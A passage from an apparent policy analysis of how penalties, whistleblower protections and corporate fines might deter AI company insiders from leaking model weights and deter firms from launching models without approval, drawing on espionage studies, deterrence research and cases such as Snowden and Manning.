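For insiders with divided loyalties, the reward is the success of another country or a cause. Of the 94 people in Herbig's study who received no payment, 24 had not sought any and acted from ideology or loyalty to another country or cause. The threat of prison may not outweigh such a commitment, and an insider loyal to another country may plan to escape there. Eight people who began spying before 1990 defected before prosecutors could bring them to trial.

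A coerced insider acts to escape a threat, such as exposure of a secret or harm to a relative, and that threat may be more immediate than the threat of prosecution. Heavy penalties can strengthen the coercer's hold. An engineer who has handed over one harmless-looking document under pressure may be afraid to report it if that first disclosure already carries ten years in prison. Promising leniency to people who come forward early would probably help more. Coercion seems to have become rare among known American spies. It was the strongest motive in five cases before 1980 and in none afterwards, though cases with frightened victims may also be the least likely to become known.

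Insiders who act from conviction think that disclosure will do good, for example by exposing a danger or by breaking a company's monopoly on a powerful model. They may count prison as a price worth paying, and a few even welcome a public trial. That doesn't make them indifferent to every obstacle. A simple version of their decision is:

expected value of leaking = P(leak succeeds) × value of the leak to the cause − expected personal cost

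An insider who cares little about punishment can still care whether the leak succeeds. If a control that stops large downloads cuts the chance of success from 90% to 30%, it removes two-thirds of the expected benefit, even for someone who doesn't fear prison. The same reasoning applies to insiders loyal to another country. A quarter of the most recent group in Herbig's study passed nothing on because the authorities intercepted them first, so for insiders motivated by a cause, detection matters most when it comes early enough to stop the transfer.

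### Showing off and carelessness

Some people leak to win admiration. Recognition was rarely the strongest motive in Herbig's cases, but it grew from 2% of all the motives the researchers recorded in the first group to 13% in the most recent. Jack Teixeira, a young US Air National Guardsman, shared classified documents with an online chat group from 2022 and received a 15-year sentence in 2024. The people a leaker wants to impress are also witnesses, so the risk of being caught is high. He may not think about that risk before posting, and a warning on the screen at that moment is more likely to work than a statute he has never read.

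A careless insider expects to gain perhaps a few minutes at most. Penalties can make people more careful in general, but they can't deter a lapse that nobody chose to make. Even training is hard to get right. Many companies send employees fake phishing emails, which imitate the messages criminals use to steal passwords, and then train whoever falls for them. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024) notes that field studies have cast doubt on how well this works and that it may harm morale.

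### Do threats make employees follow security rules?

The most direct evidence on how insiders respond to threats comes from research on company security rules. In most of these studies, employees estimate how likely and how severe a punishment would be, then say whether they would break a rule. Unlike the databases of offenders, these studies include people who have decided not to offend.

In *User Awareness of Security Countermeasures and Its Impact on Information Systems Misuse*, D'Arcy, Hovav and Galletta (2009) surveyed 269 computer users at eight companies. People who knew about security policies, training and monitoring expected more punishment and reported less intention to misuse computers. D'Arcy and colleagues also found that the perceived severity of punishment had more effect than its perceived certainty, and that the effect varied with people's moral standards. In the raw data,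 the correlations with intended misuse were apparently −0.33 for severity and −0.26 for certainty.

*A Meta-Analysis of Deterrence Theory in Information Security Policy Compliance Research* (Trang and Brendel, 2019) combined 35 studies with more than 10,000 responses. The table gives the study's average correlations with following the rules, corrected for measurement error. A correlation measures how closely two things move together. It runs from 0, for no relationship, to 1, or to −1 if one falls as the other rises. Squaring it gives the share of the variation in one that goes with variation in the other.

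| What employees expect | Correlation | Share of variation | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty of formal sanctions | 0.33 | 11% | 33 |
| Severity of formal sanctions | 0.29 | 8% | 28 |
| Certainty of informal sanctions | 0.31 | 10% | 4 |
| Severity of informal sanctions | 0.23 | 5% | 4 |
| Celerity | 0.22 | 5% | 4 |

All five matter a little, and certainty is only slightly ahead of severity. The figures for celerity and informal sanctions are less reliable because so few studies measured them. Severity was more strongly related to malicious or partly malicious acts (0.40) than to non-malicious ones (0.24), while the relationship for certainty didn't differ significantly between the two. These surveys mostly concern punishment by an employer, so they offer little support for long prison sentences for deliberate theft. Replacing a reprimand with dismissal raises a low penalty, which street-crime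 research also suggests can deter. That is very different from adding ten years to a ten-year sentence. Trang and Brendel also found only one study with a fully malicious context, and it was about copying software.

*Seeing the Forest and the Trees* (Cram, D'Arcy and Proudfoot, 2019), a larger review, covers 95 papers and sorts 401 possible influences on compliance into 17 categories. According to *A summary of prior studies on employee noncompliance behavior*, the review puts the effects of detection certainty and punishment severity in the medium range, between 0.30 and 0.50. An earlier version by the same researchers, based on 25 studies, emphasized that rewards and punishment were only weakly linked to compliance and gave more importance to employees' attitudes, norms and beliefs. These results are compatible, since a threat can have a moderate effect and still matter less than whether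 people believe in the rule.

Individual studies disagree more than the averages suggest. Of the 67 empirical tests counted in *Common Misunderstandings of Deterrence Theory in Information Systems Research* (Siponen, Soliman and Vance, 2022), 26 fully supported deterrence, 27 partly supported it and 14 did not support it. In a 2010 study by Siponen and Vance, sanctions no longer had a significant effect once the researchers accounted for the excuses people make to themselves for breaking a rule, and an insider who leaks on principle has a much better excuse than most rule-breakers.

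When surveys find that people who expect punishment report more willingness to obey, it is hard to tell whether the expectation causes the willingness, because a conscientious employee may both follow the rules and pay more attention to warnings about enforcement. People may also misjudge or hide what they would do, and somebody planning to steal a model is unlikely to tell a researcher. Trang and Brendel found no significant difference between studies that used invented scenarios and those that asked about respondents' own situations, but both usually rely on what people say about themselves.

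Siponen and colleagues found just one field experiment on how punishment affects actual violations. *Deterrent effects of punishment and training on insider security threats* (Kim, Lee and Kim, 2020) tested employees' responses to phishing attacks. Hensel and Kacprzak used a company's records to study personal internet use at work. After the company punished some rule-breakers, both punished and unpunished employees changed their behaviour, and the effect lasted for the remaining three months of data. But the study had no control group. Both studies offer better evidence about routine rule-breaking than about a rare, deliberate crime such as stealing model weights.

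### Crises before the crime

Herbig describes a common path to espionage in which a personal problem builds up over some months, and then a smaller event, such as one more bill from a divorce lawyer, makes spying seem like the only way out. At least 33% of the 209 offenders had trouble with debt, 10% had marital problems and 8% faced an immediate financial crisis just before they began. The true figures may be higher because many records lack this information. But many people who never spy also have debts or unhappy marriages, and Herbig had no comparison group, so such problems are poor grounds for suspecting any particular employee.

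The threat of prison may not deter someone under urgent financial pressure. To a person who must pay a debt next week, a sentence that might start in four years matters little. An emergency loan or a period of leave relieves some of the pressure. A higher maximum sentence leaves the debt in place, and leaking or stealing may still look like the way to pay it.

Discipline can also contribute to the crisis. Herbig cites a 2006 CERT comparison of spies and saboteurs by Band and colleagues, which found that stressful events, including employer sanctions, made the offences more likely. In many cases the organization had also ignored or missed earlier rule-breaking. Employers therefore take a risk if they ignore a worrying incident, or if they punish it harshly but leave an angry employee's access unchanged. A fair hearing may reduce the sense of betrayal, particularly after a lost promotion or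 a dispute over credit for a project.

Offering help also makes it easier for colleagues to speak up. In a 1994 poll cited by Herbig, Americans split evenly on whether someone who sees a colleague breaking security rules should report it at once or first tell the colleague to stop. If the only possible response is an investigation that could end in prison, more people may keep quiet.

None of these studies tested whether counselling or a grievance procedure prevents theft, so the argument for those measures rests on how the cases developed. The argument for removing access is more direct, because a person who can't reach the weights can't copy them, whatever the motive. CERT's Dawn Cappelli told SecurityWeek that most malicious insiders prepare before they leave and typically act within 30 days of resigning, so a company that waits until an employee's last day to close their account may be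 too late to prevent the copying.

### The staff of AI companies

AI engineers have unusually large sums at stake. In October 2025, current and former OpenAI employees sold about $6.6 billion of shares at a $500 billion valuation. The payments in Herbig's cases look small by comparison, since only 12 people who began spying after 1990 made between $10,000 and $100,000. An ordinary bribe should tempt a well-paid engineer less than it tempted a Pentagon analyst, though an engineer with heavy debts or an expensive lifestyle might still take it.

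Shares can also act as an informal sanction. If an engineer would forfeit $3 million in shares on being dismissed, and she sees a 30% chance of being caught, her expected loss is $900,000 before any legal penalty. This sanction disappears once she owns the shares outright and sells them. In August 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI alleged in a lawsuit that an engineer had sold about $7 million of company stock and copied confidential files before leaving for OpenAI.

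That allegation also illustrates career advantage, which is probably a stronger temptation in this industry than a bribe. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. California law makes most agreements not to work for a competitor unenforceable, so engineers there can change employers quickly. Each move brings the few weeks when insiders most often take material. High pay also gives recruits a reason not to steal, because they can earn a fortune legally from their skill and experience, and taking a rival's files puts that income at risk.

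Threats may deter technically skilled people less. In a 2009 study by D'Arcy and Hovav, monitoring and security training had less effect on people who were good with computers and on those who worked more days away from the office. Both descriptions fit many AI engineers, who may also know which systems keep records. A company can't rely on warnings to deter them if they can see that nobody checks the logs.

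Staff with strong views about AI are less swayed by money. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company, although he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said it would not take back the shares. He did not leak a model, and people who fear advanced AI have a reason to keep dangerous weights secret. They are more likely to disclose documents about risks. An engineer who thinks that a few companies should not control the technology has a better reason to publish weights. Among these staff, a penalty for releasing weights would therefore mainly affect believers in openness, who may regard the law as part of the problem.

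Colleagues may influence believers more than the law does. Guo and Yuan (2012) found that employees' consciences and their workgroup's disapproval deterred security violations, while the organization's sanctions had no significant effect once the researchers controlled for those two factors. An engineer who leaked a model would lose her team's respect if the team agreed that releasing it would be reckless, but not if they privately admired leakers.

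Foreign recruiters can appeal to several motives at once, offering money, a senior post and a chance to help a person's home country. Ding, the former Google engineer, expected to run his own company in China. About 40% of the Americans who began spying since 1990 were recruited, and the rest volunteered. Foreign intelligence services approached 60% of the recruits, and family or friends brought in the others, so the first approach may not look like espionage. The threat of prison could deter an engineer who understands what is happening, but it does less to deter one who thinks he is discussing a job with a friend's investor. A confidential way to check the offer would help him more.

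Nationality is a poor guide to who will accept such an offer. According to the think tank MacroPolo, about as many leading AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 came from China as from the United States. Even if a few of the researchers from China were willing to steal weights, a policy that treated them all as suspects would fall almost entirely on innocent people. It could also give some of them the kind of grievance that often comes before an insider's crime.

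## When punishment backfires: martyrs, defiance and silenced whistleblowers

A penalty can increase the offending it is meant to prevent, or create sympathy for offenders. Criminologists call this *backlash*. It is unlikely when an engineer sells model weights, because few people would admire her for it. An engineer who acts from conviction may already have admirers, and a harsh punishment can win her more. The threat of punishment for leaking can also silence employees who would otherwise report a danger.

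### Martyrs, defiance and imitators

A committed offender may get something out of going to prison. Anyone can say that they leaked on principle, but few people would accept ten years in prison for a principle they didn't hold, so a long sentence is good evidence of sincerity. A trial also brings the cause months of press coverage. For such a person:

net cost of a sentence = suffering − value to the cause of the attention and credibility

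Suppose an engineer puts the suffering from a 10-year sentence at 10 units and the gain to her cause at 4, a net loss of 6. If the figures for a 20-year sentence are 18 and 9, the net loss is 9. Doubling the sentence increases her net loss by only half, but she still loses on balance, as nearly everyone would.

Punishment can also make people angry enough to offend again. Sherman (1993), in *Defiance, Deterrence, and Irrelevance*, argued that legal punishment may reduce crime, increase it or make no difference, depending on the offender, the offence and the setting. He considers acknowledging shame essential for deterrence. People can do this when they think their punishment is fair, but those who think it unjust may refuse to feel ashamed and take a defiant pride in what they did. According to *Defiance Theory & Life Course Explanations Of Persistent Offending*, the offender's bonds to other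 people also help determine whether a sanction feels like a stigma and provokes rage.

A convicted leaker will probably never work near a frontier model again, so her defiance matters less than how other people react to her punishment. Braithwaite (2018) notes that punishing someone may fail to deter that person but still deter others slightly more. But he thinks defiance outweighs deterrence in most circumstances.

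Harsh punishment can even lead people to offend who had never considered it. In August 1969 Daniel Ellsberg, a military analyst at RAND, heard a young draft resister named Randy Kehler say that he would soon go to prison. Ellsberg later said that Kehler's example led him to copy the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. The threat of prison may have kept other young men from resisting the draft, but it also contributed to one of the best-known leaks in American history.

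### Evidence from political violence

The most systematic evidence of backlash comes from research on terrorism. LaFree, Dugan and Korte (2009), in *The Impact of British Counterterrorist Strategies on Political Violence in Northern Ireland*, examined six British measures against Irish republican violence between 1969 and 1992. They used a Cox proportional hazard model to estimate whether each measure hastened or delayed the next attack.

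The risk of attacks rose after three of the six measures, according to the Crime and Justice Research Alliance's summary. Britain detained nearly 2,000 suspects without trial. It later began treating jailed terrorists as ordinary criminals rather than political prisoners and gave local police more responsibility for security. In 1988, its soldiers shot dead three members of the Irish Republican Army (IRA) in Gibraltar. The risk fell only after Operation Motorman, a surge of more than 30,000 troops. The other two measures had no clear effect.

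Detention without trial and the Gibraltar shootings have little in common with prosecuting an engineer who has a lawyer and a jury. The dispute over prisoners' status is a closer parallel, because it concerned whether the state would recognize a political motive. Ten republican prisoners died on hunger strike over it in 1981. Voters elected one of them, Bobby Sands, to the British Parliament during his strike.

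*Examining Deterrence and Backlash effects in counterterrorism* (2015) applied the same approach to 1,713 incidents involving ETA, the Basque separatist group. After France began deporting and extraditing suspected members in 1984, the risk of a new attack was an estimated 8% to 49% higher for three years. Some of that increase may have been a reaction to Spanish government death squads operating at the same time, because the model couldn't separate their effect from that of the French measures. But police cooperation between France and Spain also contributed to ETA's long decline, so a measure can provoke retaliation at first and still reduce violence eventually. The study found no increase in violence after Spain banned ETA's political arm in 2002, though critics had predicted one.

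Both groups had weapons, recruits and a sympathetic population. A lone engineer has none of these, so backlash to her punishment would probably be weaker and slower.

### When a cause is sacred

People sometimes refuse to weigh costs and benefits at all. Ginges, Atran and colleagues surveyed 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students about hypothetical peace deals in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (2007). They classed participants as "moral absolutists" if they would not trade away a particular value for any benefit to their people. Among the settlers, 46% were absolutists who refused to give up land. Absolutists made up 54% of the students and more than 80% of the refugees.

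The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of three versions of a deal. In the experiment with settlers, the first version had Israel give up 99% of the West Bank for peace. The second added a billion dollars a year for Israel for 100 years. The third had the Palestinians give up their claim to a right of return, which was sacred to them, instead of adding the money.

Offering money made non-absolutists less hostile to a deal, as ordinary economics predicts, but it made absolutists angrier and more supportive of violent opposition. A symbolic sacrifice by the other side had the opposite effect on absolutists. Among the students, it roughly halved the odds of intense anger and disgust.

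Ginges and colleagues conclude that raising either the costs or the benefits of a choice can backfire when sacred values are involved. But their experiments tested only benefits, and people may react differently to a threat of prison than to what looks like a bribe. The deals were also hypothetical. For AI companies, the most useful result may be the difference between people who held a value sacred and those who only had a strong preference. An engineer who merely prefers open models should respond to incentives, while one who regards openness as a moral absolute may not.

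*Moving Beyond Deterrence*, a study of Israel's responses to Palestinian terrorism, tested whether governments can reduce terrorism more effectively by making it more rewarding to abstain from it than by punishing it. Conciliatory actions were generally followed by fewer attacks, while repressive ones were followed by either no change or an increase. An AI developer's equivalent of conciliation might be publishing the weights of retired models or giving outside researchers access to new ones. Nobody has tested whether either step would make someone who believes in openness less likely to leak.

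### Fair procedures and the duty to obey

Most people obey most laws without calculating the risk of punishment. Tyler attributes much of this to *legitimacy*, the belief that an authority is entitled to make rules and that people therefore have a duty to follow them. Studies that compare legitimacy with fear of sanctions generally find that legitimacy influences compliance more. Legitimacy depends more on how the authority reached a decision than on whether people like it. People want a chance to state their case, neutral and consistent decisions, an explanation, and respect.

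Threats can weaken these motives. Tyler cites Gneezy and Rustichini's experiment at Israeli day-care centres, where parents picked up their children late more often after the centres introduced a small fine for lateness. The parents seem to have treated the fine as the price of a service instead of a reason to feel guilty. An engineer is unlikely to see 20 years in prison that way, but a small fine for breaking a handling rule could lead staff who had followed it out of conscience to treat breaking it as something they can pay for.

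Fair enforcement may keep punishment from backfiring. In one experiment, police trained in fair procedures patrolled high-crime areas in large numbers, and Tyler reports that crime fell while the legitimacy of the police rose. At Ellsberg's trial, the judge would not let him tell the jury why he had copied the Pentagon Papers. A law against leaking model weights would give defendants less to resent if it let them explain why they did it, even if the explanation was no defence.

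### Long sentences for climate protesters

British courts have recently given unusually long sentences to people who disrupt public life for a cause. In July 2024 five members of Just Stop Oil, a group that campaigned against new oil and gas projects, received four or five years for planning to block the M25 motorway around London. Others got up to 30 months for planning a protest at Manchester Airport, including Ella Ward, who was sentenced to 18 months after already spending 10 months in jail, according to Index on Censorship's *Just Stop Oil climate protests feel the chill* (2025). The Court of Appeal shortened the sentences of six of 16 activists in March 2025 after their lawyers argued that the sentences were "manifestly excessive", according to ClimaTalk's *Why Did The Just Stop Oil Protestors Receive Record Prison Sentences?*

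Just Stop Oil announced the end of its disruptive protests that same month. Deterrence could explain this, but so could incapacitation, since several organizers were in prison. The group said it had won its main demand, because the government had promised to issue no new oil and gas licences.

Davies-Rommetveit, Douch and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional responses to state repression predict collective climate action intentions*, analysed survey responses from 1,375 subscribers to the mailing list of another British group, Extinction Rebellion. Respondents reported whether the authorities had surveilled, arrested, fined or jailed them, and whether they intended to take part in future protests. Those who had experienced more repression were more willing to join rule-breaking protests, even after controlling for past activism and beliefs. The standardized coefficient was 0.30 for repression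 and −0.10 for fear.

Merely expecting repression was not directly related to willingness to break rules. People who expected it felt more anger and contempt, which predicted rule-breaking, but also more fear, which predicted the opposite. Most engineers have never faced prosecution, so this result is more relevant to them. It suggests that a threat may have little net effect on people who are already committed.

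The survey is weak evidence about prison. Only 1% of the sample, about 14 people, had been to jail. Fewer than 1% of the 160,103 subscribers invited took part, and activists scared off by an arrest may have left the list. Respondents reported only their intentions. The most determined protesters may also get arrested more often.

### Ellsberg, Manning, Snowden and Winner

Chelsea Manning, a US Army intelligence analyst, sent hundreds of thousands of documents to WikiLeaks in 2010. Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), revealed its mass surveillance programmes in 2013. Reality Winner leaked a single NSA report. These three and Ellsberg are probably the best-known Americans to have leaked secrets on principle.

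| Leaker | What they expected | What they suffered |
|---|---|---|
| Ellsberg, 1971 | Life in prison | Charges carrying up to 115 years, which a judge dismissed in 1973 because of government misconduct |
| Manning, 2010 | Possibly life in prison or execution, which she wrote that she wouldn't much mind | A 35-year sentence, of which she served about seven years before President Obama shortened it |
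| Snowden, 2013 | Prosecution and the loss of his home and career | Charges carrying up to 30 years, and exile in Russia |
| Winner, 2017 | Apparently little; she told the FBI she wasn't trying to be a Snowden | A sentence of five years and three months, of which she spent about four years in prison |

The first three expected severe punishment and leaked anyway. Manning later showed the same resolve when a court jailed her for refusing to testify to a grand jury about WikiLeaks. She spent most of the year from March 2019 in jail, with fines that reached $1,000 a day. She could have ended both penalties at any time by testifying, but she never did. Such pressure does work on people who owe court fines, as the "miracle of the cells" trial found.

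Leaking continued after each of these cases. Snowden's first revelations appeared in June 2013, the week Manning's court-martial opened, when she had already spent three years in custody. Her treatment did not stop him, but he flew to Hong Kong before the stories appeared, so the threat of prison may have affected how he leaked more than whether he did. Agencies reported far more leaks in 2017, the year of Winner's arrest, and in 2018 than in earlier years, but a change of president and agencies' greater willingness to report leaks could account for much of the rise.

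These cases can't show whether severe punishment works overall. No one knows how many people read about Manning's 35-year sentence and decided to keep quiet. Agencies also tightened access to their files after the leaks, so later changes in leaking may have nothing to do with punishment. Fame is also unusual among punished leakers. Terry Albury, an FBI agent who leaked documents about the bureau's surveillance of minorities, received four years in 2018 and never became a symbol on the scale of Snowden.

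### A believer in openness and a worried safety researcher

An engineer who believes that powerful models should belong to everyone would want the weights to be public, so reporting to a hotline or regulator would not satisfy her. A heavy sentence would fit her view that companies and governments are hoarding the technology, and others who share that view might treat her as a martyr.

The prosecution of Aaron Swartz, who campaigned for free access to research, provoked this kind of reaction. In 2011 US prosecutors charged him over the mass downloading of academic articles, and the charges eventually carried a theoretical maximum of decades in prison. He died by suicide in January 2013, before trial. Academics posted their own papers online in tribute, and members of Congress proposed "Aaron's Law" to narrow the federal hacking law, but it never passed. Swartz won sympathy partly because many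 people thought the articles should be free and saw little harm in the downloads. Someone who leaked a model that then helped someone else make a weapon would probably get far less sympathy.

A safety researcher who has found that her company is hiding a dangerous test result wants somebody to act on it. She would leak a report or an email rather than the model's weights, and might not leak anything if she could tell someone with the power to intervene.

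People as committed as Manning are rare, and a severe penalty may deter many others who are tempted to leak. Suppose 1,000 employees could leak a model. Ten are committed believers, each with a 2% chance of leaking it over ten years, and the other 990 each have a 0.2% chance. We would then expect about 2.2 leaks. If a harsh penalty doubles the risk among the believers and halves it among everyone else, the expected number falls to about 1.4. The penalty would increase leaks only if at least 48 of the 1,000 employees were believers.

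The figures are invented, but they show why a penalty can still be useful even if it provokes a few people. Espionage records also suggest that only a minority of spies act on principle. Severe penalties look less worthwhile if the larger group was unlikely to leak anyway, or if a publicized trial wins new people to the cause. In either case, limiting access would reduce the risk from both groups without making anyone a martyr.

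### How a ban on leaking can silence warnings

A penalty for publishing model weights need not threaten safety researchers, because they can describe a danger without releasing the model. A broader offence, such as a ban on any unauthorized disclosure about a frontier model, would make sharing test results or internal emails as legally risky as publishing the weights. An employee who is unsure what the law allows may then say nothing, and the company's managers may be the only other people who know about the danger.

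Existing trade-secret law partly protects whistleblowers. Since 2016, a person has been immune from liability for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity doesn't cover disclosures to journalists or reports of dangers that break no law. An employee who made such a disclosure would still be unlikely to face criminal prosecution, since she doesn't intend to benefit anyone economically, but her company could threaten to sue.

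Employers have other ways to keep people quiet. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws were little help, because they mostly protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried the employees involved nothing illegal. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) also describes a senior OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January 2026, within weeks of objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said it fired her for sex discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. Whoever is right, other employees may take the case as a warning.

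### What the law protects

California's SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against certain employees who report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with the power to investigate. The employee must reasonably believe that the developer has broken the act or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The federal FRONTIER Act uses the same casualty and damage thresholds for such a risk. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports and send monthly updates to the person who made the report.

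Late amendments to California's AI law narrowed who qualifies for whistleblower protection, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). The final text covers employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It may not cover a contractor, or a product engineer who happens to see a hidden test result. California's general whistleblower law protects other employees who report violations of law, but many dangers are legal and so fall outside it.

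The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act is broader. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors who report to Congress, the attorney general, a regulator or a suitable person inside the company. They could report violations of federal law, a "substantial and specific" danger to the public, or a security weakness that might let someone steal advanced AI technology. An employee who might otherwise leak to prove that the weights were badly guarded would have a legal alternative. Workers who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back with double back pay, and no confidentiality agreement could waive these rights.

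Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but identify several gaps:

- It protects a report of danger only if the company failed to respond "appropriately", so an employer could point to almost any response as a defence.
- It leaves out violations of state law, including SB 53.
- It may not cover outside evaluators who test a model under a partnership with the developer.
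- It does not protect workers from retaliation through their visa status.

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. His office announced that 22 groups had endorsed it (*Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*), but as of June 2026 it had not moved since being referred to committee (Legisletter, *S. 1792*). That month, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues consider the amendment the best chance of a vote. Congress was also considering three broader frontier AI bills in early December. None would override stronger state laws (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*), so California's protections could remain in force alongside them.

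### Can a safe channel replace a leak?

The safety researcher's choice depends on how likely each route is to work and how much it would harm her. Suppose getting the danger fixed is worth 10 units to her, and staying silent is worth nothing. Each value in the table is the chance of success multiplied by 10, minus the expected harm to her.

| Situation | Leak to the press | Report to a regulator | Best choice |
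|---|---|---|---|
| Weak protection | 8 − 4 = 4 | 3 − 2 = 1 | Leak |
| Heavier penalty for leaking only | 8 − 9 = −1 | 3 − 2 = 1 | Report |
| Heavier penalty that might also cover reports | 8 − 9 = −1 | 3 − 5 = −2 | Silence |
| Strong protection and a regulator that acts | 8 − 4 = 4 | 5 − 0.5 = 4.5 | Report |

A heavier penalty can lead her to go to the regulator instead, but only if she is sure that reporting is safe. Better protection alone would not be enough here, because she doubts that the regulator would act. Even if reporting carried no risk for her, it would be worth 3 units, less than the leak.

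Official channels for reporting wrongdoing in intelligence agencies have sometimes failed and sometimes worked. Thomas Drake, an NSA official, took his concerns about waste and surveillance to his superiors, the Defense Department's inspector general and congressional staff. He later spoke to a reporter, and prosecutors charged him with ten felonies in 2010. The case collapsed the next year, and he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour. Edward Snowden has said that without Thomas Drake there would have been no Edward Snowden. In 2019, an intelligence officer used the official procedure to report President Trump's dealings with Ukraine. Officials held the complaint back for weeks, but it reached Congress and led to Trump's first impeachment without the officer having to give it to a newspaper.

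An AI regulator would need staff who can understand technical warnings, and it would need the power to demand the evidence behind them. Because some warnings will fail even then, Gitau and colleagues want the federal bill to also protect public disclosure when other channels have failed or would be futile, or when the danger is imminent and serious. The European Union's whistleblower directive protects public disclosure in similar circumstances. Lawmakers could allow public disclosure of test results and internal documents while still forbidding anyone to publish a model's weights.

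## Companies that deploy without permission: fines, inspections and personal liability

In some ways a company should be easier to deter than an engineer acting alone. It has lawyers who know the penalties and weeks to weigh them, and it can't disappear after launching a product to the public. But several people share the decision to launch, while shareholders who had no part in it pay most of the fine. Regulators may also depend on the company's own records to learn what it knew about the model.

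### Who gains and who pays

Corporate crime differs from other white-collar crime mainly in who benefits, according to Simpson, Rorie and colleagues (2014) in *Corporate Crime Deterrence*. They give the example of a tax chief at the conglomerate Tyco who directed back-dated transactions so that the company could avoid reporting a $170 million capital gain. The scheme helped Tyco's finances rather than his own, though managers who break the law for an employer can still gain indirectly, through a bonus or a promotion.

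Suppose an executive will earn a $2 million bonus if a model launches on time, and launching without approval gives the company a 30% chance of a $500 million fine. The company's expected fine is $150 million. If the executive owns 0.1% of the shares, she bears only $150,000 of that, so she can profit from a launch that is a bad bet for the shareholders. The board could correct this by cancelling her bonus or dismissing her, but only if it finds out who made the decision and she still works there.

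Waiting for approval can also cost a company revenue. OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November 2026, roughly 20% below its internal expectations, at least partly because its latest model was poorly received, according to a report cited by Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. That implies a gap of about $12.5 billion a year, or $34 million a day. No regulator had delayed the model, but the gap gives some idea of what a developer can lose when customers prefer a rival's product. A company will expect to lose less by waiting if it trusts regulators to stop its rivals from launching early.

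A public launch is visible to anyone, but the test results that came before it are much harder to see, and outsiders may never learn about a model that runs only inside the company. Volkswagen sold diesel cars for years with software that switched on the full pollution controls only when it detected an official emissions test. Researchers at West Virginia University helped expose the deception by measuring the cars' emissions on the road. An AI developer that runs its own safety tests could similarly choose which results to report.

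Fines can discourage companies from investigating their own staff. The law professor Jennifer Arlen pointed out in 1994 that a company that does so creates evidence against itself. If the fine is the same however thoroughly it investigates, it may prefer not to investigate at all. Reducing fines for companies that report themselves is one way to weaken that incentive.

### How large a fine should be

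The usual rule for setting a fine follows from Becker's economic model of crime. Let g be the company's gain from an unapproved launch, h the harm to everyone else, p the probability that the company has to pay, and F the fine. A company that cares only about money launches if:

g > p × F

The launch benefits society as a whole only if g is greater than h. To make the company's choice match that condition, the expected fine has to equal the harm, so p × F = h, and therefore:

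F = h ÷ p

If an unapproved launch does $200 million of harm and regulators penalize one such launch in four, the fine should be $800 million. A company that would gain $150 million then waits for approval, while one that would gain $300 million launches anyway. If regulators set the fine at $200 million, equal to the harm, the expected fine would be only $50 million and both companies would launch.

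To deter every unapproved launch, lawmakers need a fine larger than g ÷ p, the company's gain divided by its chance of being fined, so that the expected fine exceeds the gain. In *Prices and Sanctions* (1984), the legal economist Robert Cooter argued that charging for harm works well when officials can measure it. When they know what people ought to do but can't measure the harm, he favoured a penalty that jumps sharply once someone breaks the rule. Officials can easily check whether a company waited for approval but have little idea how much harm a new model will do, so Cooter's argument supports a fine based on the company's gain.

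Either version of the rule requires an estimate of p. The best estimate for corporate crime comes from securities fraud. In 2002 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after the Enron scandal, and its clients had to find new auditors, who had good reason to examine the books closely. *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) found that existing frauds came to light much more often at these companies than at others. This suggests that only about a third of frauds come to light in normal times, and that about 10% of large American public companies commit securities fraud in an average year.

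The one-third figure is, if anything, too high, because it is based on the assumption that the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud at Andersen's former clients. It would be too low if those clients were more dishonest than other companies. If the figure is correct, a fine for fraud should be three times the harm.

A public launch is much easier to detect than fraud, so the fine for it need not be much larger than the harm. If regulators would detect only one in ten cases of secret internal use, the fine for that should be ten times the harm. The AI Kill Switch Act, a U.S. House bill, does not list the difficulty of detection or the company's gain among the factors officials must consider when setting a fine.

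### Too large to pay, or small enough to accept

A company cannot pay a fine larger than its assets. Steven Shavell showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that people who can't pay for all the harm they might cause take too little care and do dangerous things too often. Suppose a company with $10 billion in assets is considering a launch with an expected harm of $5 billion, and regulators penalize one such launch in five. For the expected fine to equal the expected harm, the fine would have to be $25 billion. The company can pay only $10 billion, so its expected fine is $2 billion, and it will launch if it expects to gain more than that.

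This limit is a strong reason to penalize the launch itself instead of waiting for a disaster. Forlini cites a person familiar with OpenAI's finances who says the company has $130 billion on its balance sheet. Suppose a launch carried a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected harm would be $1 billion, but because OpenAI could pay at most about $130 billion afterwards, its expected cost would be only $130 million. The company could, however, pay the full amount of a $1 billion fine for launching without approval, whether or not anything went wrong.

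A fine can also be so small that people treat it as a price and stop feeling guilty. Parents seem to have done this in Gneezy and Rustichini's *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), which reports that late pickups roughly doubled at six of the ten Israeli day-care centres studied after those six introduced a fine of about $3, and stayed high after they dropped it.

Corporate managers may feel less of that kind of guilt to begin with, since weighing costs is already part of their job. In July 2019 Facebook's share price rose on reports that it would pay $5 billion to settle a US privacy case, a record amount but only about a month of its revenue. The rise suggests that investors saw the fine as a cost the company could absorb, though it doesn't prove that the fine did no harm, since they had already expected one of roughly that size.

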